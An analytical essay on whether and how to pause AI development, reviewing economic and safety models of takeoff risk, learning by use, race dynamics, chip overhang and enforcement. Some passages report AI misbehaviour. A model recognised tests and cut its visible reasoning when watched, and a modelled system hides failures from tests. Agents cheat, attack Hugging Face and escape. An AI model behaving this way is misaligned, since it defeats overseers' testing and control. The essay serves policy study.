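Christiano says that if a company built very powerful AI and then delayed deployment, there is a good chance that somebody would steal or leak it (thezvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). A pause in Phase 2 therefore requires much better security than AI companies have now, and they would have to put that security in place before the pause begins.

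### A rule that responds to tests

In another version, Bostrom assumes that nobody knows how risky the system is, whereas so far the decision-maker has known. When AGI first exists, its risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Safety research lowers the risk as before, and researchers run a new test each time they have cut the remaining risk by another 20 percent. A system with a 30 percent risk at the time of a test has a 30 percent chance of failing it.

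The seven possible risks average 50 percent, and research lowers this average to 40 percent by the first test. If the system passes, the estimate falls to 24 percent, because safer systems are more likely to pass. If it fails, the estimate rises to 64 percent. After a second test, the estimate is 13 percent for a system that has passed both and 56 percent for one that has failed both.

Two systems with very different test results shouldn't have the same launch date, so the best plan is a rule for deciding whether to launch or keep working, based on the time and the test results. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, following this rule means launching within a year or two unless the system was very risky to begin with. The rule is only slightly better than the best fixed date, which Bostrom attributes partly to having made the tests infrequent and imprecise. They can identify a very dangerous system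 but can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

Real tests can be worse than this, because a system may behave differently when it knows somebody is testing it. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model Astra could recognise a test about half the time. When testers told it that somebody was reading its reasoning, it wrote much less. Suppose a system with the same ability to recognise tests hid half of its failures. Passing the first test would then lower the estimated risk from 40 percent to 34 percent, rather than to 24 percent.

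Someone also has to act on the results. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, but the company released the model anyway. Bostrom says the value of testing depends crucially on whether decision-makers are willing and able to change their plans in response to the results.

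### Gan's scenario

Gan models the approach to superintelligence in more detail, using a worked example from the AI Futures Project. The takeoff in the example begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, it lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of permanent loss of control. A legal limit on the risk each company may take, one of the project's four policy options, cuts that to about 40 percent.

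Three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, when capability rises through the upper half of its range. Capability rises slowly for the first year, then accelerates as AI speeds up its own development.

Companies divide their computing power between customers, research on more capable models, and safety research. At full speed these get 45, 50 and 5 percent. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge S, which lowers both state hazard and step hazard:

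λ = (h + k · v) · e^(−S)

Here λ is the hazard per month, h is the state hazard of the current model, k is the step hazard per unit of capability, and v is the speed at which capability rises. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

To find how quickly research produces this knowledge, Gan works backwards from the two percentages. A 75 percent risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and a 40 percent risk to 0.511. Gan assumes the regulation works like a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff. For the pause to explain the whole reduction, each month of research at the usual level must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard, a rate Gan calls the fitted productivity. Twelve months then reduce the later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, and the danger during the pause adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511.

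### Why two promises can conflict

A regulator in this scenario commits to a risk ceiling and a deadline. The risk ceiling limits the total hazard to 0.0492 a month, just under a 5 percent chance of disaster each month. The deadline says that no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a rival might catch up in that time. The takeoff can therefore last at most 30 months.

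The final model is the hardest to keep below the ceiling. Without any safety knowledge, its state hazard would be 2.82 a month, which would make disaster more likely than not within about eight days. That is 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve the hazard 5.84 times to bring it down to the ceiling.

Even a company that did nothing but safety research would need a long time for this. It would use 20 times as much computing power for safety as usual, but in Gan's model it would learn only 2.74 times as fast, because extra computing power brings diminishing returns. At the fitted productivity, each halving would take 2.94 months, or 17.2 months for all of them. If research is less productive, the minimum is longer:

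minimum months = 17.2 / a

where a is productivity as a share of the fitted value. At 0.57 the minimum reaches 30 months, the longest takeoff that the deadline allows. Below 0.57, no policy can keep both promises. Slowing down or changing the order of the research doesn't help, because companies still need the knowledge and can't produce it any faster.

The regulator has to make these promises before anyone knows the true productivity, so the relevant value is the lowest one it cannot rule out.

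| Lowest productivity that remains possible | Minimum months of learning | Can the regulator promise both? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34 | No |
| 0.6 | 29 | Unknown |
| 0.69 | 25 | Yes, at a cost of 13 percent of five-year services |
| 1 | 17.2 | Yes, at a cost of 4.1 percent |

The 17.2 months is a minimum because a company also needs some computing power to build the stronger models. For values between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan can neither find a policy that works nor prove that none exists.

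### Learning first, then resuming

Under the policy that works from 0.69 upwards, companies stop improving their models for the first 12 months and use all their computing power for safety research. They then develop new models at the original full-speed pace, a year behind schedule.

This is possible because companies' computing power doubles every six months in the scenario and is four times as large after the pause. They can then repeat the original development with an eighth of their computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety research.

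If productivity is 0.69, the final model only just meets the ceiling, and this policy leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe. At the fitted productivity, the policy leaves a 2 percent risk, compared with 75 percent at full speed. These risks are low because the hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of the 30 months. A hazard exactly at the ceiling for the whole period would add up to a 77 percent risk.

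This safety requires customers to go without AI services for 30 months. Gan estimates that they lose 13 percent of the value of services over five years. The percentage is low only because computing power and model quality grow so much that most of the five-year value comes after the takeoff. Over the first two years, the loss is 100 percent. Companies and governments seem very unlikely to accept that, since hospitals and businesses already depend on existing models.

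Customers lose much less if the regulator can rule out any productivity below the fitted value. The version with the smallest loss has 7.5 months of learning and then gives customers 39 percent of the computing power. They lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value but still about half of the two-year value, and the remaining risk is 8 percent. Better evidence about safety research would therefore be valuable even if it didn't make any model safer, because the regulator could keep the same promises with less loss to customers.

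All these figures follow from judgments rather than measurements. The AI Futures Project offers its percentages only as an example and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of the takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Gan chose several other values for illustration, including the division of computing power. If the takeoff lasts 36 months at full speed, the two productivity limits fall from 0.57 and 0.69 to 0.50 and 0.59. But the policy that works from the second limit then reduces five-year services by 43 percent instead of 13 percent.

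The minimum learning time also depends on the initial risk. If a regulator keeps the same ceiling and fitted productivity but puts the risk of a full-speed takeoff at 5 percent rather than 75, the final model is about 27 times less dangerous, and the minimum learning time falls from 17.2 months to about three. Much of the conflict between the two promises therefore comes from assuming a 75 percent risk.

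### Early or late in the takeoff

The AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown is most valuable late in the takeoff, when going too fast is more dangerous and researchers have smarter AI systems to help with alignment. Gan uses the same scenario to compare starting dates for a 12-month pause that moves research computing power into safety work. The result depends on how much more productive safety research becomes, and on how much of what researchers learn from early models still applies to the final one.

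| Productivity of safety research at the end, compared with the start | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start the pause | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | All | 0 | 15 percent | 15 percent |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15 percent | 15 percent |
| The same | Half | 2.1 | 31 percent | 31 percent |
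| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30 percent | 27 percent |

Waiting to pause helps noticeably only if later research is much more productive and early knowledge loses much of its value. Even then, it lowers the risk by only 3 percentage points. Starting too late does far more harm. If productivity stays the same and all early knowledge still applies, a pause that begins after month 16.7 raises the total risk, because by then the current model is already very dangerous to operate and little later danger remains for research to prevent.

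Gan and Bostrom disagree less than they seem to. Gan's takeoff starts when AI can already do all of a company's software engineering, so even a pause in month 0 gives researchers strong models to study. They differ mainly in how they treat the finished system. Gan counts the danger of each month in which a model operates, whereas in Bostrom's model a finished AGI causes no deaths until launch. Bostrom's late pause is therefore better than Gan's early one only if a company can keep the system securely contained.

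A late pause is also hard to time. With a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month and the assumptions in the last row of the table, only a pause that starts between months 13.5 and 15.8 keeps both promises. The regulator would have about ten weeks in which to start it, while capability was rising faster than ever.

The AI Futures Project gives similar reasons for starting early. A government that plans to wait for a milestone may change its mind, or may still be debating whether AI has reached it when AI passes a more dangerous one. Earlier restrictions also give officials practice. The team is confident that aggressive pacing should start at about the point where Gan's takeoff begins. Its members' median estimates for that point fall between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to start aggressive pacing now, but all support a moderate trial. Gan's figures suggest that we would lose little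 by starting early, so it seems better to pause a few months too early than to risk missing the right moment.

### Whether waiting makes AI safer

All of these results assume that safety research works. Gan fitted the productivity of that research to the AI Futures Project's belief that regulation would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, so the fitted figure is not evidence that the research works. McAleese's guess of one percentage point a year is less than 3 percent of Gan's figure. At that rate, Gan's minimum learning time would be more than 50 years.

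Some kinds of slowdown would do harm if safety research achieved nothing. Gan considers a rule that limits research on more capable models to 7.7 percent of computing power, which lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 30. If the extra time produces no safety knowledge, the rule raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because state risk builds up for longer.

Amodei argues that safety research has become much more productive. He thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. In his view, studying their alignment risks would have been like learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models are worth studying.

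This is a good argument that researchers now have something relevant to study, because they can test remedies on models that cheat and break into computers. But Amodei doesn't show how much of the danger such remedies would remove. Irving also doubts that results from current models will carry over to models smarter than their supervisors, which is a serious problem for Gan's policy of learning first. If half of the early knowledge no longer applied by the end, that policy would need research to be more productive than the fitted value.

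In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause in AI development. According to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied that pausing right away would increase the risk of an AI takeover, and asked, "Pause to do what?" He would support a later pause, when AI systems are about to start rapid self-improvement, to make sure that they are well monitored, robustly aligned and able to align their successors.

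Christiano's answer to Patel's question is that companies should pause progress on the algorithms behind frontier AI until their security and alignment are ready for faster development, and work on both in the meantime. Security is a useful goal because it depends less on scientific luck than alignment does. A company can make its models harder to steal even if alignment research achieves nothing that year. Christiano also thinks there is a reasonable chance that within a year companies will build AI much better than humans at almost everything. If he is right, the moment Patel wants to wait for may be only months away.

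Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a few years would be enough. Bostrom notes that they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity through the transition. These people would need decades to be born, grow up and learn the subject. Others who are less certain of disaster share some of this doubt. *We're Not Ready* says nobody can put a timeline on the scientific breakthroughs alignment needs, and even decades might not be enough. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the AI Futures Project's longer-term plan, write that alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months. The plan allows a pause to continue indefinitely if the problem remains unsolved, and Kokotajlo expects that it will not be solved in time.

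Pessimism about research is not always a reason for a long pause, because Bostrom's basic formula can favour launching at once when progress is very slow. Yudkowsky and Soares reach the opposite conclusion because they think launching now would almost certainly end in disaster, leaving living people hardly any chance of a longer life.

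## Whether to learn before deploying or by deploying

In most of the models so far, waiting helps because researchers use the time to make AI safer. Waiting can also help if people just learn how dangerous AI is, as they do from the tests in Bostrom's model. Even a technology that will probably do more good than harm can be worth delaying if adopting it is irreversible and better information will come later. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping the choice open.

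OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that farmers could clear. If they wait, they can still clear it once biologists know whether it contains valuable genetic information, but nobody can bring back the original forest after it is cleared. Waiting has no option value if nobody learns anything from it or during it. Delay can also do irreversible harm. Global warming, for instance, continues while governments wait for better science, and people will die while they wait for superintelligence.

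### An example with two periods

Suppose a new technology brings benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. It has a 25 percent chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage worth 30 per period, for a net loss of 20. Its average value is 10 − 0.25 × 30 = 2.5 per period, so adopting it at once and keeping it for both periods is worth 5 on average.

Now suppose that adoption is irreversible, but scientists will know by the second period whether the technology is harmful, even if nobody uses it. People who wait gain nothing in the first period. In the second, they adopt the technology only if it is safe. Waiting is therefore worth 0.75 × 10 = 7.5, which is more than 5.

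The answer changes if people can discover the harm only by using the technology. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this dependent learning, as opposed to independent learning, where information arrives whatever people decide. Let x be the share of the economy that adopts the technology in the first period, and suppose that x is also the chance of discovering any harm by the second. If no harm appears, everyone else adopts it too. With irreversible adoption, this plan is worth

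2.5 + 7.5x − 5x²

The best choice is an x of 75 percent, which is worth 5.3. Waiting one period (an x of zero) is worth only 2.5, because it reveals nothing.

The table shows how much of the economy should adopt the technology in the first period, with the value of the best plan in brackets. It also includes a technology that has a 40 percent chance of harm and loses 2 per period on average.

| Chance of harm | Reversible? | Information arrives with time | Information arrives only through use |
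|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | Yes | All of it (10) | All of it (10) |
| 25 percent | No | None (7.5) | 75 percent (5.3) |
| 40 percent | Yes | None (6) | All of it (4) |
| 40 percent | No | None (6) | None (0) |

If adoption is reversible and people can learn only by using the technology, even the one with a 40 percent chance of harm is worth adopting. People lose 2 on average in the first period, but they then have a 60 percent chance of gaining 10 in the second. If adoption is irreversible, they should never adopt it.

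Fisher and Hanemann add that it matters how much use is needed to get the information. Suppose a trial in 5 percent of the economy would be certain to reveal any harm. If the chance of harm is 25 percent and adoption is irreversible, running the trial first is worth 7.4, almost as much as getting the information without any deployment.

### Why adoption might start slowly

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that the risks of a new technology become clearer with time. Each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, such as mass unemployment or crippling cyberattacks. If the disaster comes, every sector using the technology suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one will ever come, however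 few sectors have switched.

In a simple version of the model, a sector should switch when

N − O > μλη · [ O / (ρ − g_O) + (d − 1) · N / (ρ − g_N) ]

where

- N and O are the sector's output with the new and the old technology
- μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming
- λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming
- η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back
- d is the yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of N
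- ρ is the discount rate
- g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the two technologies

The left side is the immediate gain from switching. The right side is the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology, including the old technology's lost output.

Acemoglu and Lensman give an example with a 20 percent initial chance that a disaster is coming, an average of 20 years before it strikes if it is, and a 50 percent chance that a sector cannot switch back. The discount rate is 4 percent, and the old technology grows by 2 percent a year. The table applies their formula to sectors with different levels of damage.

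| Yearly damage after a disaster | Years before switching, if the new technology grows 2.6 percent a year | Years before switching, if it grows 3.8 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to output | 18 | 9 |
| Three times output | 35 | 48 |
| Five times output | 43 | 59 |

Adoption starts slowly and then accelerates. At 3.8 percent growth, the safer half of the sectors take about 39 years to switch, and the more dangerous half take another 11. Part of the initial delay comes from assuming that both technologies start out equally productive, so the first sectors to switch gain little.

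Faster growth makes the safest sectors switch sooner but the dangerous ones later. Damage grows with the technology because misusing a more capable system does more harm. A permanent loss that starts at 1 a year and grows at 2.6 percent is equivalent to losing 71 today, and at 3.8 percent it is equivalent to losing 500. Delay also matters less when growth is faster, because more of the benefits lie far in the future.

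This result applies only where the damage would exceed the technology's output. If the damage would be smaller, faster growth favours faster adoption. The model also requires growth to stay below the discount rate, so with a discount rate of 4 percent it cannot represent the double-digit growth that some AI developers predict.

Companies adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. In another example, a company would do damage worth five times its output, but it counts only about 2.2 times its output as its own loss. At 3.8 percent growth, it adopts the technology after about 40 years instead of 59. The wrong sectors may also adopt it first. For example, disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies.

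A tax equal to the expected damage that each company ignores would solve both problems, but the government would need to know that damage for every sector. A simpler policy bans the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen and lets companies in other sectors choose whether to adopt it. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might itself provide information, which could justify experiments in a few sectors.

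### When only use reveals the harm

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans challenges the assumption that information about AI's harms comes with time. He calls this kind of learning "lab learning". It works for drugs and building materials because they behave similarly in tests and in ordinary use. But laboratory tests cannot easily show how AI will change schools, where it might discourage students or give them better teaching. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* adds misinformation and job losses to the harms that are hard to assess without real use.

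The two-period example with learning through use follows Gans's model. Let b be the benefit per period, d the damage if the technology is harmful, μ the probability of harm, and δ the weight on the second period. If adoption is reversible, everyone should adopt at once as long as

μ ≤ (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

(The formula in the 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which does not follow from the model.) With the numbers from the example and equal weight on both periods, the limit is 50 percent, compared with 33 percent if people could learn nothing. Learning by using a technology can therefore justify adopting it at a higher risk of disappointment than users would otherwise accept.

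If adoption is irreversible, learning through use makes optimists more cautious and some pessimists bolder. With a 25 percent chance of harm, everyone would adopt at once if there were nothing to learn, but the possibility of learning reduces first-period adoption to 75 percent. With a 35 percent chance, nobody would adopt if there were nothing to learn, but the possibility of learning makes it best for 46 percent of the economy to start.

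Gans has in mind harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, rather than human extinction. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, he favours small experiments over a pause, because they can reveal harms while it is still possible to limit the damage.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) derive a rule for such experiments. The regulator first decides whether a company may release its product to everyone or must test it on a limited group of users. After a test, the regulator decides between full release and withdrawal. A tax would not work as well, because the regulator cannot observe how dangerous the company believes its product is. Their real-world example is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave only selected users access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the model's risks before a wider release.

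### A speed limit that responds to evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning both over time and through use. In their model, a technology is either good or bad, and a company can scale it up but never back down. The company knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more willing than society to take risks, because it keeps more of the gains or bears less of the harm. The regulator does not know what the company will learn or exactly how the company's interests differ from society's.

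They propose an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if it made the decision itself, using only its own information. The company can scale up to that level untaxed, but no further. The regulator updates the limit as evidence arrives.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule guarantees society a better worst-case result than the speed limit. If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no rule can beat the regulator's own best plan. Society never does worse under the speed limit than under that plan. The company may stay below the limit because it has private bad news or expects to learn more. If a company this willing to take risks prefers to hold back, society benefits from its caution too.

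In the two-period example with irreversible adoption and a 25 percent chance of harm, learning through use would lead to a 75 percent limit on adoption in the first period. Without that limit, a company that bore only half the damage would adopt the technology everywhere at once. But if the company privately discovered that the technology was harmful, it would not adopt it at all, as society would want.

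A company with private proof of safety would still have to obey the limit, so the rule gives the best guarantee but not necessarily the best average result. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only rule with that guarantee that is time-consistent, meaning that the regulator would never later prefer to replace it. Companies therefore have less reason to expect the regulator to give in. The approach still works if people use the time to make a bad technology safe.

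The theorems do not show how fast AI should progress. In June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the pause proposed in 2023 looked premature in hindsight, because stronger models had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal.

### Chatbots, agents and superintelligence

The papers give different advice largely because they make different assumptions.

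| Paper | Reversibility | Source of information | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Some sectors cannot switch back | Time | Start with the safest sectors, then accelerate |
| Gans | Both cases | Mainly use | Adopt quickly if reversible, and often partially if not |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | The company can withdraw its product | A limited trial | If the risk is uncertain enough, test before full release |
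| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Irreversible | Time and use | Cap the technology and adjust the cap as evidence arrives |

Chatbots fit Gans's reversible case best. A company can change or withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own computers, and many social effects appear only once millions of people use it. But some uses are hard to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that schools might be unable to stop using chatbots even after it became clear that students were learning less. A developer also cannot recall a model it has published for anyone to download.

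Releasing autonomous agents is harder to reverse. A company can switch off its own agents, but it cannot take back stolen data or be sure of finding every copy of an agent that has escaped. Researchers can learn a good deal about agents before release. Vaid, for example, found that cheating spreads through groups of agents, and did so without giving the agents to any customers. Limited trials therefore suit agents well, provided the company can contain the agents.

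A failed superintelligence launch could be completely irreversible, and a small trial might not reduce the damage. In the two-period example, using a harmful technology in 5 percent of the economy causes only 5 percent of the damage. But a single escaped superintelligent system could cause a catastrophe, after which nobody could try again with what they had learned.

Waiting to launch a superintelligence therefore has option value only if people can learn about its risks without launching it, for example by studying weaker models. If some information is available only from the system itself, developers would have to build it and test it in isolation, as in Bostrom's Phase 2, and the test could be dangerous.

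### Whether weaker systems prepare people for stronger ones

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says releasing models gradually helps society prepare. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), he aims to "acclimate" people to AI. In an interview that Guerreiro and colleagues quote, he says the only way to address the risks properly is "to ship product and learn". Altman has a commercial interest in this view, but there is a good argument for it. Gradual releases let companies fix security flaws and let governments learn which rules work while mistakes are still fairly small. If developers kept every model secret until they had a superintelligence, everyone else would have to adjust all at once.

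People may learn the wrong lesson from years without a disaster. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) warn that if harms are rare and extreme, a company may become just optimistic enough to continue when society would prefer it to stop. A hard limit protects against this, but losses can be unlimited under a simple tax.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, 20 years without a disaster reduce the estimated chance of one from 20 to about 8 percent. But if half of that initial risk could come only from AI much more capable than any in use during those years, the estimate should fall only to about 15 percent, because the years without a disaster provide no evidence about that half.

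New evidence can also change the meaning of old results. A model's good behaviour in tests is less reassuring once researchers discover that it can tell when it is being tested. Irving expects a "phase shift" when models surpass their supervisors, which is another reason to doubt that current lessons will still apply. Practical lessons, such as how to report incidents and repair software quickly, seem more likely to remain useful than evidence that today's models behave well.

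Gans's argument for learning through use mainly supports using models widely when people can correct their failures, rather than building stronger models sooner. During a pause on new capabilities, society would keep learning from existing models but would learn less about the stronger ones it delayed.

The regulator also has to keep learning for an adaptive limit to work well. *Robust Technology Regulation* therefore stresses expertise in government. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should build the capacity to govern AI now, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about it. Governments that act too early could design rules badly, and if they wait too long they could miss the chance to regulate AI effectively.

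## How a pause could fail or make things worse

The calculations so far assume that a decision-maker can start and end a pause at will. Bostrom lists fourteen ways a real pause, or the campaign for one, could backfire. He finds many of them quite plausible but does not estimate how likely they are. Some also conflict with others. For example, a pause that drives investors away is unlikely to leave companies with a huge stock of unused chips when it ends. The list is therefore more useful for designing a pause than for adding up objections to one.

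### Why developers go faster than they want to

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis quickly agreed, according to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. But a company that slows down first can lose customers, investors and researchers to rivals that release a better model. 80,000 Hours points out that since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

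*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race between teams to build AI. Each team chooses a level of precaution s between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI is safe. Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is its skill minus s, and the fastest team wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

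Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses precaution s, the follower can win only by cutting its own precautions to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore accepts defeat only if s is at most Δ / e, and the leader chooses

s = Δ / e

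or full precautions if the lead is at least e.

For example, suppose full precautions take 12 months, the leader is 3 months ahead (Δ = 0.25), and hostility (e) is 0.75. The leader then takes only a third of the precautions, and the chance of disaster is 67 percent. A six-month lead reduces it to 33 percent, and a nine-month lead to zero. Less hostility has the same effect as a longer lead. If e were 0.25, a three-month lead would be enough for the leader to take full precautions. With no lead, both teams drop every precaution. These numbers are extreme because the model assumes that an AI built without precautions always causes a disaster.

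Both teams would gain from an agreement to take full precautions. In the example with a three-month lead, the leader's expected payoff would rise from 0.33 to 1 and the follower's from 0.08 to 0.25. But a follower that secretly cut its precautions to just under 75 percent would win the race and get almost 0.75. The agreement therefore works only if each team can check the other's precautions.

Inspections that only reveal who is ahead could make the race more dangerous. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, because they can work out how few precautions they can get away with. Inspectors should therefore also confirm that everyone is keeping to the agreed precautions. In more recent models by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) and by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), the rival also chooses its strategy, whereas Gan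 represents the rival by a fixed deadline.

Developers may be overestimating what they would lose by coming second. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* describes a common belief that the first company with a fully self-improving model will pull permanently ahead. The article finds this unlikely, since the lead changes regularly and followers might be only a month or two behind. But it also suggests that the heads of the top companies do not trust each other with so much power. This distrust makes coming second seem worse, even if nobody expects a permanent winner.

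### Whether China would overtake the United States

If American companies stopped and Chinese companies continued, China could take the lead and launch a superintelligence with fewer precautions. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project estimates the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. Mint also puts the leading Chinese models only a few months behind.

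A rival that takes 12 months to close a six-month gap is moving at half the leader's usual speed, possibly because it has less to copy. Developers can train their own model on a stronger model's answers (distillation) or steal its algorithms. The AI Futures Project therefore argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones.

The effects of a long pause depend heavily on whether a rival can keep up its speed without copying. If American companies stop for two years and a rival six months behind continues at half speed, the rival ends up six months ahead. If it continues at full speed, it ends up 18 months ahead. Nobody has measured how much Chinese progress depends on copying. A steady gap of a few months would be consistent with copying, but also with starting later and moving equally fast.

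The gap between American and Chinese models also depends on chips. According to Mint, Chinese models are unlikely to fall much further behind unless the United States gets better at denying China the most advanced chips. An advantage in chips would help American companies regain the lead after a short pause, but a pause of several years would give Chinese chipmakers time to expand.

Bostrom adds that campaigning for a pause could draw attention to AI's strategic importance and intensify competition between countries. This probably matters less now than it would have a few years ago, because Washington and Beijing already seem to recognize that importance. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that neither government took up the companies' call to slow down.

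### A jump when the pause ends

An overhang is a stock of unused chips or algorithms that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump when the pause ends. In Gan's scenario, companies' computing power doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of the computing power used. If companies spend a 12-month pause serving customers and buying more chips, then go back to putting half their computing power into more capable models, the takeoff takes about 11 months instead of 18. The pause therefore delays the end of the takeoff by only about five months.

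The table applies Gan's equations to other cases. It assumes that computing power starts doubling every six months again once the pause ends.

| Length of pause | Computing power keeps doubling every 6 months | It doubles every 12 months during the pause | It stops growing during the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 11-month takeoff | 14-month takeoff | 18-month takeoff |
| 24 months | 6.5-month takeoff | 11-month takeoff | 18-month takeoff |

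The table includes only chips. The AI Futures Project warns that companies could also use a pause to stockpile training data, and that engineers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

A faster takeoff gives people less time to notice problems at each level of capability. In the first case in the table, companies pass through each level 1.35 to 2 times as fast as they would without the pause. If step risk rises with speed, as in the earlier example with a ζ of 1.5, it is 16 to 41 percent higher at each level. This increase would cancel only part of the pause's benefit if a year of safety research removed nearly two thirds of the later hazard, as Gan's fitted rate implies. If the research removed only a few percent, the pause could leave the world less safe.

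Chips would build up into an overhang during a pause only if companies kept buying them. A pause on training would remove one reason to buy chips, but using them to serve customers would still be profitable, so investment would probably slow but not stop. Political pressure could slow it further. The Indian Express' *The AI bubble has lost its bubble-blower. But don’t grieve just yet* reports that current and incoming governors in nine US states have promised or imposed pauses on new data centres, stalling 41 percent of the country's planned capacity.

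Regulators can also limit how fast companies use the stock of extra computing power. Gan's policy of learning first, for example, puts much of it into safety research, which makes the takeoff safer. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes another proposal, a ten-year pause in which manufacturers would stop making chips that can train models and produce only chips for running existing ones.

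None of this stops people from inventing better algorithms, which would get more out of existing training chips. In Bostrom's extreme case, the pause lasts until people can build superintelligence on consumer hardware, and nobody can control its development any longer.

### Secret and military work

A ban that exempts national security could move the most advanced work into the military. The same researchers and chips would then serve defence contracts, with more emphasis on destructive uses and less public oversight. Bostrom thinks this could make an AI-assisted coup more likely and alignment work less competent.

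If a pause pushed AI research into the military, the military might drop limits that private companies had kept. A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War makes this more plausible, though it does not show that a pause would move research there. In Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Ball, who drafted much of the US government's AI Action Plan, says that Anthropic's contract restricted the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. When the department tried to renegotiate and Anthropic would not give up these restrictions, the department declared Anthropic's models a supply-chain risk. This stops defence contractors from using them, though it was unclear how broadly.

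A pause without a military exemption would avoid this only if governments could detect secret programmes. Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so many chips and so much electricity. Research on algorithms is much easier to hide, since a small team can do some of it with few chips. Secret programmes would lack paying customers and could not recruit openly, so they would probably progress more slowly than today's companies. They could still be more dangerous, because outsiders would not learn about accidents.

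### The powers needed to enforce a pause

In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days, then restricted OpenAI's too. In *AI #175*, thezvi objects that the government has set a precedent for using export controls on models, or for ordering companies to withdraw them at 90 minutes' notice because of a misunderstanding.

Some supporters of a pause were pleased anyway. In *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Shapira says the government acted "like a clown show" and from bad motives, but showed that it can stop a model. Prakash Narayanan, a co-host of the programme Shapira was speaking on, called such unstructured enforcement "a little bit of a small tyranny" because it can look selective and vengeful.

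Both are right, but the June order and the dispute over military use show that officials can already punish AI companies without any law on pausing. A clear law could limit their discretion as well as add to it. The AI Futures Project points out that a limit on the use of computing power would apply to all frontier companies equally, so a government could not use it to punish a company it disliked. A cap on each company's estimated risk would be easier to abuse, because the estimates depend on the assessors' judgment.

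thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, accepts that pacing AI means giving some group of people power over its course, and that there are reasons to worry about this. His answer is to work out the best way of doing it.

Bostrom fears that enforcing a pause could move the world in a totalitarian direction. The risk depends partly on how long the pause lasts. At first, inspectors would need to watch only a limited number of very large data centres. But as chips and algorithms improved, developers could train dangerous models in smaller data centres, so inspectors would have to watch more places and more people. A pause of one or two years would therefore need much less surveillance than one of several decades.

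### False alarms and bad rules

A pause that comes too early could make later pauses harder. People may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Bostrom thinks warnings can also lose credibility if governments ignore them and no catastrophe follows.

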